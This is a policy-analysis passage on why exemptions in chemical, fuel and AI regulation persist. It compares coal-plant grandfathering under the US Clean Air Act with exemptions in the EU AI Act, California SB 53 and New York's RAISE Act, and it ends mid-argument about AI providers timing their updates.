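# Exemptions in Chemical, Fuel and AI Regulation: Why They Persist and How They End

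## What exemptions are and where AI law uses them

The United States has banned leaded petrol for road vehicles since 1996, but small piston-engined aircraft still burn it because the ban does not cover aviation fuel. An exemption, or carve-out, is a provision that frees some actors, uses or products from a rule that would otherwise cover them. Most laws that control hazards contain several exemptions, typically for laboratories, armed forces, small firms or equipment already in use. The first laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) follow the same pattern. Some exemptions end on schedule, while others persist, meaning they outlive the reason legislators gave for them.

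### Five forms of exemption

How long an exemption lasts depends partly on its legal form, because the form settles who has to act to keep it or to end it. Five forms recur in chemical, fuel and AI law:

- A scope exclusion defines the rule so that it never reaches the activity, as with aviation fuel and the ban on leaded petrol for the road. Nobody has to apply for it or renew it. It ends only when a legislature, or an agency with the power to do so, rewrites the definition.
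- A grandfather clause frees plants, products or systems that existed before a set date. The US Clean Air Act of 1970, for example, set federal emission standards for new and modified industrial plants and left most existing ones to the states. The owner largely controls how long the exemption lasts, since it ends when the owner retires the plant or rebuilds it enough to count as new. A legislature can also set a final date.
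- A size threshold frees anyone below a set quantity, revenue or headcount. American hazardous-waste rules ask much less of a business that produces no more than 100 kilograms a month. A firm loses the exemption by growing past the line, and everyone near the line loses it if the regulator lowers it.
- An individual waiver frees one applicant or one use, on request and usually for a limited time. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out substances that deplete the ozone layer, governments that wanted to keep using the fumigant methyl bromide after its phase-out had to nominate each critical use and win the other members' agreement. If nobody applies again, the waiver lapses.
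- A delayed start date frees everyone, or one group, until a certain day. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years before its first controls bound them. The delay ends by itself, and only a new decision can extend it.

Scope exclusions, grandfather clauses and size thresholds therefore stay in force if the regulator does nothing, while waivers and delays expire. A sunset clause, which ends a rule or an exemption on a set date unless someone renews it, can make any exemption expire by default.

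Legislators can still override the default at the last moment. The European Union's rules for many high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that entered into force six days earlier, on 27 July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The delay also widened a grandfather clause that largely exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the rules start. The clause now covers a recruitment tool launched in early 2027, which would have had to comply under the old dates.

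### The reasons legislators give

Some aircraft engines need the octane that lead supplies, and the standard argument for exempting their fuel is that lead has no substitute. The nearest equivalent in AI law is a lack of means to comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation, states in its recitals that technical standards and national governance and assessment bodies were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. This is a weaker reason than a missing chemical substitute, because part of the delay came from work that the member states themselves were required to do and had not finished.

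Legislators often justify exemptions by both low expected harm and the cost to small actors. California's legislature did so in SB 53, its 2025 law on the most advanced AI models (enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It wanted to track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. That would remove the reason for the exemption, but the exemption does not end automatically when such risk arises.

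The EU's 2024 AI law gave relief to small and medium-sized enterprises. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended several of these measures to a new class of "small mid-cap enterprises", reasoning that firms that outgrow the original category face similar burdens and then come under the rules for large companies. The same argument could be made for firms that outgrow the new class.

The stated reasons for exempting defence are constitutional as well as practical. The EU law's recitals cite Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states, and describe public international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, dispute that the treaty required the exclusion. They cite *La Quadrature du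 Net*, a 2020 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the treaty's national-security clause does not make EU law inapplicable. The case concerned telecommunications companies that stored personal data, so it is clearer support for regulating private suppliers than for regulating armies.

Constantino and van der Linden give innovation as the reason for the European research and open-source exemptions. They also warn that developers may misuse both, and that the meaning of "free and open source licences" is unclear.

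The usual argument for a grandfather clause is that it is fair to companies that have already invested. A company that followed the old rules when it built a plant cannot recover the money it spent, and a later standard imposes a cost the company had no chance to plan for.

The last reason, the need for votes or a signature, seldom appears in a preamble, but it is fairly visible in the history of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating an amendment with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment shrank the group of developers with the heaviest duties. It replaced a test of computing power with a test of revenue, above $500 million a year,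 and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. This sequence strongly suggests, but doesn't prove, that lawmakers agreed to the narrower scope partly to get Hochul's signature.

### Three AI laws and the terms they use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators use the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model as a proxy. The threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the EU and 10<sup>26</sup> in California and New York. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would reach the EU threshold in about twelve days at full speed, and the higher one in a little under four months.

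The EU and state figures also work differently. Above the EU figure, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra duties. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may designate a model below the figure. In the two states, the figure is part of the definition of a frontier model, and it covers later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

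The strictness of a fixed threshold changes over time, because larger training runs bring more developers over it and more efficient training means a capable model can stay under it. The Commission must adjust the EU threshold when such changes make that necessary. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the state's definitions, but any update would require the legislature to act.

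An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The EU exemption covers only open-weight models that have a free and open-source licence permitting use, modification and distribution, and public information about their architecture and use.

The EU AI Act of 2024 bans a few practices and sets safety and documentation requirements for high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, with stricter rules for those that pose "systemic risk". The Digital Omnibus amended the Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording together.

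California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning their own testing or use of unreleased models. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a basic report when it deploys a new model and must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

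California has continued to add AI rules since passing SB 53. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, one of which bars unregistered auditors from doing covered work starting in 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Later that month, he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Those regulations could eventually cover developers that SB 53 exempts.

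New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. But it cuts the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make further rules.

### The exemptions in each law

Most of the exemptions in these laws are scope exclusions or size thresholds, which stay in place until someone changes them. The closest thing to an individual waiver is Article 52(2) of the AI Act, which lets a provider whose model exceeds the computing threshold argue to the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk.

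The European Omnibus made one change that is hard to classify. It moved machinery to a list of products regulated mainly under their own sector's law, so most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI in machines. Constantino and van der Linden, discussing the same arrangement for transport, call it a different way of imposing the requirements, not an exemption. That description holds for machinery if the Commission adds matching requirements to machinery law, which it must do in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028.

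Only the AI Act's provisions on existing systems have expiry dates. One has just passed. Providers whose systems for generating synthetic text, images, audio or video were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to mark the output as artificial. The Commission must report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that, but the research, military and open-source exemptions continue unless legislators amend them.

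| Exemption | EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026 | California SB 53, as enacted in 2025 | New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Systems and models solely for scientific research and development, Art. 2(6). Research, testing and development before release, except tests in real-world conditions, Art. 2(8). No expiry date. | **No such exemption.** Sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, § 22757.11(e)(2). | Accredited New York colleges and universities, for academic AI research, § 1426(1). Empire AI, a state-backed research computing consortium, § 1426(2). No expiry date. |
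| Military | Systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, Art. 2(3). No expiry date. | **No exemption for the military by name.** "Catastrophic risk" leaves out lawful federal activity, § 22757.11(c)(2)(B). The act gives way where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, section 5(d). No expiry date. | **No exemption for the military by name.** "Catastrophic risk" leaves out lawful federal activity, § 1420(3)(b)(ii). No expiry date. |
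| Open-weight | Open-source systems, unless high-risk or subject to Art. 5 or 50, Art. 2(12). Open-source general-purpose models, from some documentation duties and from appointing an EU representative, unless they pose systemic risk, Arts. 53(2) and 54(6). No expiry date. | **No such exemption.** | **No such exemption.** |
| Small developer | **No full exemption.** Simpler quality management for small and medium-sized enterprises, Art. 63(1). Lower ceilings on some fines for small mid-caps, Art. 99(6a). No expiry date. | Developers with no model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, § 22757.11(h)–(i). Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less, from the framework and internal-use duties, §§ 22757.11(j) and 22757.12. Yearly review, § 22757.14. No expiry date. | Developers with no model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, § 1420(8)–(9). Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million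 or less, from the framework and internal-use duties, §§ 1420(10), 1421 and 1422(2). No expiry date. |
| Existing systems | High-risk systems on the market before the rules start, until a significant design change, Art. 111(2). No expiry date, except 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. General-purpose models from before 2 August 2025: expires 2 August 2027, Art. 111(3). Components of certain large EU databases: expires 31 December 2030, Art. 111(1). Generators of synthetic content: expired 2 December 2026, Art. 111(4). | **No exemption by name.** The duty to publish a report arises only for new or substantially modified models, § 22757.12(c). | **No exemption by name.** The duty to publish a report arises only for new or substantially modified models, § 1421(3). |

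## Why exemptions outlast their reasons

Most exemptions in the three AI laws have no expiry date, but keeping an exemption is justified while its original reason holds. It becomes persistence once that reason has weakened or gone. Telling the two apart means restating the reason as a factual claim and checking whether it is still true.

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 led to strict exhaust standards for new cars but gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) no power to set them for cars already on the road. This did fairly little harm, according to Huber (2011), in *Transition Policy in Environmental Law*, because drivers soon replaced old cars with cleaner ones. Regulators then applied the same scheme to heavy diesel trucks, whose engines typically run 300,000 to 400,000 miles before a rebuild and a million or more before the owner scraps them. Officials had also thought diesel smoke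 was mainly unsightly, but researchers later linked it to cancer and lung disease. Neither fast replacement nor low harm could justify exempting old trucks, but the federal exemption stayed.

The usual reason for a grandfather clause is fairness to investors, which weakens as a reason as owners earn back what they spent. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, argue that exemptions for existing plants create bad incentives unless they have significant limits, and that fairness does not justify unlimited ones.

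### Measuring persistence

Persistence has three useful measures: years past the expected end, the volume still exempt, and growth in scope.

In 1972 the US Congress set a new health and environmental standard for pesticides and required the EPA to review, between October 1974 and October 1976, every product already on sale. The agency finished after 2000, at least 24 years late. In 1977 lawmakers expected coal-fired power plants to last about 30 years, but *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) found that over 40 percent of the coal boilers active that year were still operating in 2018.

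At least 30,000 pesticide products were on sale when the 1972 law passed, and fifteen years later the EPA still had not fully assessed most of them. The number of products is only a rough guide to volume, since farmers used some far more than others. Tonnes sold or people exposed would be better measures. Volume can also fall while the legal exemption stands, as it did when drivers scrapped their old cars.

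An exemption grows in scope when it reaches actors or uses it did not originally cover, as when the European Union decided in 2026 to extend small-firm relief to "small mid-caps". Such growth is evidence of persistence only if the original reason for the exemption does not apply to the new actors or uses. In the EU case, legislators argued that the original reason did apply to small mid-caps.

We can count the years an exemption has lasted past its expected end only if someone stated when they expected it to end. Scope exclusions often come with no such statement, so volume and scope are the only measures left.

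### What keeps an exemption in place

An exemption usually saves each beneficiary a visible sum, while the pollution or risk is spread thinly across everyone else, so the beneficiaries have more reason to lobby. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, adds that people who would lose from a change are more certain of their losses than people who would gain are of their gains, and that the cost of strict rules for new plants falls on factories nobody has built yet. Even a large and scattered group can resist if each member faces a bill. When California began notifying drivers in late 1964 that they would have to fit pollution controls to used cars, so many complained that lawmakers withdrew the requirement within months.

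Existing firms can also profit from the burden on newcomers. A pollution limit may lead firms to cut output, which raises the price, sometimes above their average cost. The extra profit would normally attract competitors until it disappeared. A stricter standard for new plants discourages those competitors, so the exemption can both protect existing firms' profits and save them the cost of compliance.

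Firms then make investments that rely on the exemption, which raises the cost of ending it. In Stavins's model, a competitive firm keeps a machine until its yearly maintenance cost equals its net revenue. A rule that applies only to new machines makes them more expensive, so firms buy them only if each machine can earn more. That higher revenue also makes it worth maintaining old machines for longer. In the simplest case, with no interest and maintenance costs that start at zero and rise steadily, a machine's life is √(2M/c), where M is the price of a new machine and c is the yearly rise in maintenance cost. A rule that raised the price of new machines by half would extend a 20-year life to about 24.5 years. Truck owners faced this incentive. Manufacturers said emission controls would add $6,000 to $10,000 to the price of their 2010 models.

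Exempt firms often hold the facts a regulator would need to end the exemption, such as what a substitute costs and how well it works. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, notes that lobbyists who know more than legislators have an incentive to conceal whatever hurts their case. An exemption can leave the regulator with even less information, because an exempt firm may have no need to test against the standard. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting a firm from a standard but still requiring it to report. This is politically feasible because disclosure rules are relatively cheap to follow and, as Huber observes, typically apply to old and new firms alike.

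Even a well-informed legislature has to act to end a permanent exemption. Temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in what happens if nobody acts, but Gersen argues that this difference matters a great deal, because blocking a repeal is almost certainly easier than passing a law. In the first US Congress, Elbridge Gerry similarly warned that the president or a single house could block the repeal of a law with no expiry date. Slow agencies can also prolong exemptions. Existing hazardous-waste facilities in the United States could operate under looser standards until the EPA decided on their permits, and because thousands of applications were waiting, the looser standards lasted for years.

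Often, nobody has the job of rechecking the original premise, or whoever has it lacks the power or staff to do it. When scientists discovered the dangers of diesel exhaust, the EPA had no authority to order changes to trucks in use. It did have authority over pesticides, but too few staff. Its pesticide office asked for 100 more technicians and got money for 15 to 20. To save time, the office accepted test results already on file without checking whether they met current scientific standards. California has assigned a state department to recheck its frontier-model definitions but has not given it the power to change them.

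The pesticide case shows that lobbying is not always the only reason exemptions persist. Congress originally gave existing products very little extra time, and the review overran largely because the agency could not do the work. Once the review had stalled, manufacturers did press Congress to leave the law as it was.

### A simple model of renewal

Suppose legislators review an exemption every T years and renew it each time with probability r. The exemption lasts at least one period, reaches a second with probability r, a third with probability r<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The expected number of periods is 1 + r + r<sup>2</sup> + … = 1/(1 − r), so the expected life is T/(1 − r) years.

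| Chance of renewal at each review (r) | Expected life under annual review | Expected life under five-yearly review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 5 years | 25 years |
| 0.9 | 10 years | 50 years |
| 0.95 | 20 years | 100 years |

A few very long-lived exemptions raise these averages. When r is 0.9, slightly more than half of exemptions end by the seventh review, which is 7 years under annual review and 35 under five-yearly review. An exemption with no expiry date has no T, but the same reasoning applies to repeal. With a 2 percent chance of repeal each year, it also lasts 50 years on average.

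The 0.9 is only an illustration. Gersen had no comprehensive data on renewals, and *Temporary Legislation* includes examples of both renewal and expiry. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no influence on employers, but it let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. An estimate of r from famous cases would probably be too high, because scholars tend to study exemptions that lasted.

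The chance of renewal may also depend on how often reviews happen. Legislators who face the same question every year may start renewing out of habit. If a switch from five-yearly to annual review raised r from 0.9 to 0.98, the expected life would still be 50 years despite the extra reviews. Quandt reports in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* that American sunset laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. Gersen expects repeated review to improve decisions where uncertainty is high, because legislators can use what they have learned between reviews. Kysar (2011) disagrees, arguing that sunset provisions do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

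Renewal rates also differ between exemptions, which lengthens the average life. If half of all exemptions have an r of 0.82 and half have 0.98, the average r is 0.9. Under annual review, the first half last between five and six years on average and the second half last 50. The overall average is about 28 years, compared with 10 if every exemption had an r of 0.9.

The model also treats an exemption as either in force or gone, but many exemptions shrink. If r is 0.9 and each annual renewal also cuts the exempt volume by a fifth, the expected total over the exemption's life is about 3.6 times the first year's volume, compared with ten times without the cuts. *After the sunset* argues that temporary laws can continue to affect behaviour after they expire, so an exemption's effects may also outlast its legal end.

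### Exemptions as the price of a rule

The real alternative to a law full of exemptions may have been no law at all, rather than a perfect law. California's experience with used cars is good evidence of this. The state tried to regulate existing cars along with new ones and gave up almost at once, and some commentators thought the episode had permanently discredited regulating existing cars. By 1974, nineteen regions of the United States were planning compulsory changes to perhaps 20 million used cars, but the first round of plans had failed by early 1977. The federal standards for new cars survived and reduced car emissions despite a huge increase in miles driven.

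Environmental groups have often made the same calculation. Huber describes them as willing to accept relief for existing firms if it is "the price of progress". Political compromises also produced the exemption for coal plants, according to the history by Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke summarized in *Grandfathering Coal* (2016).

Congress made a damaging concession in the 1972 pesticide law and later fixed much of the damage. The law promised compensation to anyone left holding stocks of a banned pesticide, to be paid from the EPA's own budget. This gave the agency a reason not to ban popular products, and by 1980 it had processed only one round of claims. But some commentators think the law might not have passed without the promise, which would have left Congress with no law to improve. In 1988 Congress raised registration fees to pay for faster reviews. Large manufacturers agreed, partly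 to regain public trust and head off state regulation, and partly because the fees put more pressure on the small firms with which they were in dispute over test data. The EPA eventually put all pesticides, old and new, on the same fifteen-year review cycle.

This is a good reason to accept some exemptions, but an exemption needed to pass a law in quiet times may not be needed after a disaster. After the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal, Congress made companies liable for cleaning up even waste they had dumped legally. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, it forced some single-hulled tankers into early retirement.

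A rule with an exemption can also be temporarily worse than no rule. If old machines pollute more than new ones, a stricter standard that exempts the old machines can increase total emissions, because owners put off replacing them. Stavins expects this problem to be most serious for power plants and buildings, which wear out slowly.

An exemption also doesn't have to be permanent to win votes. A time limit makes it less valuable to the firms that receive it, but perhaps not by much. Suppose an exemption is worth v a year to a firm, and the firm values each year's benefit at a fraction δ of the previous year's. By Gersen's method, a permanent exemption is worth v/(1 − δ), and one that ends after n years v(1 − δ<sup>n</sup>)/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, a ten-year exemption is worth about 65 percent as much as a permanent one, and a twenty-year exemption about 88 percent. Legislators could therefore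 offer firms most of what they want and still set an end date. But the date has to be credible, because firms that expect a renewal will invest as if the exemption were permanent.

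## Exemptions for existing plants and AI systems

The exemption for old American coal plants had no end date, so Congress never had to renew it. Lawmakers expected owners to eventually retire each plant or rebuild it so thoroughly that it counted as new and came under the rules. The EU AI Act similarly exempts high-risk AI systems already on the market unless they are significantly redesigned, which makes the coal plant exemption its closest precedent.

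### How old and new plants came under different rules

Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, a large boiler whose construction began after 1971 could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. States were mainly responsible for regulating older boilers, and had to meet national limits on pollution in the surrounding air.

In 1977 Congress widened the gap between the rules for new and existing plants by creating New Source Review, a permit programme for new and substantially altered plants. A large new utility boiler now had to remove up to 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide its coal would otherwise produce. In practice this meant installing a scrubber, which strips the gas from the exhaust. According to Bialek and colleagues, the EPA estimated that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and $0.8 million to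 $2 million a year to run.

Congress also intended the programme to limit the old plants' exemption. An owner who made a "major modification", roughly a physical change that increased emissions, would need a permit and modern controls. Lawmakers did not expect the exemption to last long. Senator Howard Baker thought most of the 200 coal plants then more than 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years.

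### Why the exemption keeps old plants open

Suppose a new plant costs $450 million to build, lasts 30 years and costs $30 million a year to run. Ignoring interest, construction costs $15 million a year over the plant's life, for a total of $45 million a year. A utility should replace its old plant once running it costs more than that.

Now suppose every new plant needs a scrubber that adds $90 million to construction costs and $2 million to yearly running costs. The new plant then costs $18 million plus $32 million, or $50 million, a year. If the old plant's running costs rise by $500,000 a year, the utility waits ten more years before replacing it.

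The same scrubber rule would speed up replacement if it covered both plants. If the utility fitted a $90 million scrubber to the old plant and ran the plant for ten more years, it would pay $9 million a year for the scrubber, $2 million to operate it, and $45 million for the plant's other costs. The total would be $56 million a year even before those other costs rose, so the utility would replace the plant at once.

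A scrubber also makes each hour of operation more expensive. Grid operators generally use the cheapest plants first, so an exempt plant tends to run for more hours a year as well as more years.

### Why the modification test did not end the exemption

The test was vague about what qualified as routine maintenance, which did not count as a physical change, and about the baseline for judging whether emissions had increased. Richard Revesz said in *Grandfathering Coal* that routine maintenance was largely "in the eye of the beholder" and that owners pressed hard to widen the exemption.

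Some of the work that owners did cost far more than routine work. A Duke Energy representative admitted in a court case that by the late 1980s, several of the utility's exempt plants were often or always out of service. Duke would normally have scrapped them, but between 1988 and 2000 it replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers, at several times the original cost of the whole generating unit, though inflation presumably explains some of the increase.

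For two decades, the government did little to enforce the test. According to Bushnell and Wolfram's *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (2006), the first major case against a power company began in 1988, when the EPA decided that Wisconsin Electric's plan to overhaul several coal units was not routine. A court agreed in 1990, but a 1992 rule allowed projects that raised emissions if the increase came from better efficiency or growth in demand.

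Enforcement became much more aggressive in November 1999, when the Department of Justice sued seven utilities and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over work going back 15 to 20 years. It wanted the owners to install modern controls or shut the plants immediately, and sought penalties of up to $27,500 a day for each violation. The utilities replied that the EPA had redefined routine maintenance after the fact.

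A strict test created a different problem by treating some efficiency improvements as major modifications. In 2000 Detroit Edison proposed replacing failing turbine blades with a newer design that would have made two units more reliable and more fuel-efficient. An EPA regional administrator ruled that this was a major modification. To satisfy the agency, the company agreed to keep the plant's output at its earlier level, which gave up part of the benefit. Other owners had reason to think it was safer to leave old equipment alone.

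Bushnell and Wolfram tested whether owners of existing power plants held back investment to avoid New Source Review. They used plants that already had scrubbers as a comparison group, since the owners of those plants had little to fear from review. When enforcement tightened in the late 1990s, plants without scrubbers cut capital spending by more than the comparison group. But their operating and maintenance spending changed little, and they lost no fuel efficiency. A later version of the study, *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, found no discernible effect on emissions either. This is fairly good evidence against the coal industry's claim that New Source Review was the greatest barrier to efficiency at existing plants. It is weaker evidence about the long run, since a plant can go without investment for a few years before its performance suffers.

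In August 2003 the EPA reversed direction and issued a rule that treated replacement work as routine if it cost no more than 20 percent of the plant's capital cost in one year. As Bushnell and Wolfram describe it, the rule would have let an owner spend the price of an entire plant over five years without triggering review. A federal appeals court blocked the rule before it took effect and struck it down in 2006.

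### Effects on retirement and pollution

The final version of *Still your grandfather's boiler* has the most detailed estimates. Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) assembled yearly records of coal boilers from 1985 to 2018 and compiled state sulphur rules from 1976 to 2019, largely by hand. State rules matter because an old boiler exempt from federal review might still face a strict state limit.

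In the 2022 draft, the researchers compared exempt boilers with boilers subject to review, after adjusting for age, size, location, growth in electricity demand and other sulphur rules. Review applied first to large utility boilers and, by 1989, also to much smaller industrial ones, so boilers of similar age could have a different legal status. An owner who plans to close a boiler soon will buy low-sulphur coal rather than a scrubber, so the retirement decision partly determines which coal a plant burns. To deal with this reverse causation, the researchers predicted the sulphur content of each boiler's coal from the coal mined nearby.

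In the published results, Bialek and colleagues found that the exemption reduced a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year, or about 48 days. The extra sulphur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion in damage a year.

If 2.4 points is 60 percent of the retirement rate without the exemption, that rate was 4.0 percent a year (2.4 ÷ 0.6), and the rate with the exemption was 1.6 percent. If both rates stay constant, a boiler still open in any given year has the following remaining lifetimes.

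| | Without the exemption | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of retirement each year | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| Average remaining life | 25 years | 62.5 years |
| Time until half have retired | 17 years | 43 years |
| Share still open after 41 years | 19% | 52% |

As a rough check on the last row, slightly more than 40 percent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still open 41 years later, which is closer to the figure in the exempt column. Real retirement rates are not constant, since old boilers wear out and cheap natural gas closed many of them in the 2010s, so 62.5 years is not a forecast for any actual plant. The median coal plant in the Midwest does retire at about 60 years old, though, according to grid-operator figures cited in Earthjustice's *The Cost of Federal Mandates to Retain Fossil Burning Power Plants*.

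The damage estimate is less certain than the retirement estimate. The draft put damage as high as $65 billion for 1998 alone, even though it found a smaller effect on retirement, of 1.5 percentage points. Both versions count only sulphur dioxide and leave out any harm from other pollutants.

Bushnell and Wolfram's evidence on retirement, which they call suggestive, is more mixed. Plants in strictly regulated areas were more likely to retire than plants elsewhere, which suggests that other pressures outweighed the exemption. But those in strict areas were much less likely to retire when neighbouring areas were strict too. This fits the theory, because an owner who can build a replacement under looser rules nearby gains less from keeping an exempt plant.

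An exemption can delay the replacement of old plants without making the whole law counterproductive. *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy* (Heutel, 2010) examines owners' choices to replace a boiler, add a scrubber or switch to cleaner coal, with a model fitted to data from 1985 to 1995. In 1985, 87 percent of boilers were exempt from the federal standards for new plants. In the model, ending the exemption that year would have cut power-plant emissions by 60 percent by 1995, compared with the baseline.

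Heutel also simulated looser standards for new plants while keeping the old ones exempt. As expected, owners built more new boilers, but emissions still rose because more of the new boilers burned coal instead of oil or gas. At least in this model, the law with its exemption was better than a weaker law, though a law without the exemption would have been far better than either.

Congress reduced the old plants' advantage without repealing the exemption. The 1990 amendments required coal plants of any age to hold a tradable permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. The requirement applied to the largest boilers first and to most others later. This gave owners some reason to clean up old plants, even those that never triggered New Source Review. Bialek and colleagues similarly found, in a draft paper, that the exemption distorted decisions less in states with strict sulphur rules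 of their own.

### When exempting existing plants is justified

The best economic reason to exempt an existing plant is that adding controls later usually costs more than designing them in, so a standard can be worth its cost for a new plant but not for an old one. *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act*, a 2016 essay by Revesz and Jack Lienke in The Regulatory Review, accepts this but argues that the case for exemption weakens over time, because old equipment becomes more expensive to maintain and pollution controls tend to get cheaper. The cost difference therefore supports a temporary exemption much better than an indefinite one.

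Revesz and Lienke find the fairness argument less persuasive, because investors know that laws change, and governments do not usually compensate them when demand falls or a competitor invents something better. Nash and Revesz share this doubt. They also reject the Bush administration's argument that a looser modification test would help the environment by encouraging upgrades. They concede that it would encourage some upgrades, but argue that it would discourage other desirable ones that owners would otherwise have made.

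In *Grandfathering Coal*, William Bumpers, a lawyer who has represented coal-plant owners, defended the original decision. He argued that requiring immediate controls on every major source in 1970 would have been politically impossible, and wasteful because many plants were not causing local air to exceed the national limits. Old plants also remained subject to those limits through state plans. Lienke replied that these plans had worked badly. States often failed to enforce them, courts gave new deadlines to plants that missed the old ones, and owners built tall chimneys that sent pollution into other states.

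Bumpers is probably right that Congress could not have imposed the new-plant standards on all plants at once, but it had other options. The Clean Water Act of 1972, for example, gave existing factories five years to meet a fairly lax standard and six more to meet one almost as strict as the standard for new factories. Revesz and Lienke also suggest that Congress could have ended each power plant's exemption when the plant turned 30 years old. By 2012, more than three-quarters of American coal capacity was more than 30 years old.

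### How the AI Act treats existing high-risk systems

Article 111(2) of the AI Act resembles the American rule for old coal plants. If a high-risk system reaches the market before the high-risk rules start, the Act, apart from its outright bans, applies to the system's provider and users only if the system later undergoes "significant changes" in its design. The Act sets no date by which an unchanged system sold to a private customer, such as a company's recruitment tool, must comply.

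The exemption for AI systems is broader in one way than the one for coal plants. A utility with an exempt boiler could not build an identical boiler next door under the old rules. The European Parliament and Council explained in 2026 that the AI exemption covers a "type and model", not just an individual unit. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling new units afterwards without extra certification, as long as the design stays the same. The number of exempt units in use can therefore grow after the deadline.

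Exempting later copies of a system gives providers an incentive to sell at least one unit before the deadline. It also weakens the usual case for a grandfather clause. A customer who bought a system before the deadline may deserve protection from an unexpected cost, but that reason doesn't apply to someone who buys a copy five years later.

### How the postponement enlarged the exemption

The 2024 text of Article 111(2) exempted systems that reached the market before 2 August 2026. In their 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council replaced that date with a reference to the start of Chapter III, which contains the high-risk rules. The new wording is slightly unclear because parts of Chapter III already apply. The recitals refer to the start of the "relevant provisions", so the sensible reading is that the cut-off now follows the postponed start dates of December 2027 for listed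 uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The postponement extended the exemption for products by more than it delayed their rules. The European Commission noted when proposing the amendment that the high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, depending on the system. Products had the later date, so their rules were delayed by 12 months, to August 2028. But the old exemption had a single cut-off in August 2026, so the cut-off for products moved by 24 months. A medical device launched in March 2027 would have had to comply from August 2027 under the old text, but under the new one it is exempt until its design changes significantly.

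No official count of exempt systems exists, but the effect of moving the cut-off can be roughly estimated. The Act entered into force in August 2024, two years before the original cut-off. If providers launched new designs at a steady rate from then on, moving the cut-off would increase the number of exempt designs launched since the Act entered into force by two-thirds for listed uses and double it for products. The increases would be larger if AI grew faster, and smaller if products were withdrawn or significantly redesigned.

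Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the combination of the delay and Article 111 "a loophole", according to agentliability-eu's *Digital Omnibus AI Act Delay Explained 2026* (2026). Providers needed more time because technical standards were late, but that doesn't explain why a system launched during the extra time should stay exempt after the standards are ready.

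### Why frequent updates make AI different

The owner of a coal plant might consider a major overhaul once a decade or less often. Many AI providers change their software every few weeks, so an exemption that ends at the first significant change could be short. Suppose a provider updates a system monthly and each update has a 5 percent chance of counting as significant. The exemption would then last 20 months on average. If a plant owner overhauls a boiler every ten years, with a 50 percent chance of triggering review each time, the boiler would keep its exemption for an average of 20 years.

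This comparison assumes that providers do not plan their updates around the test. Coal-plant owners did plan around it, and an AI provider has two obvious ways to do the same.

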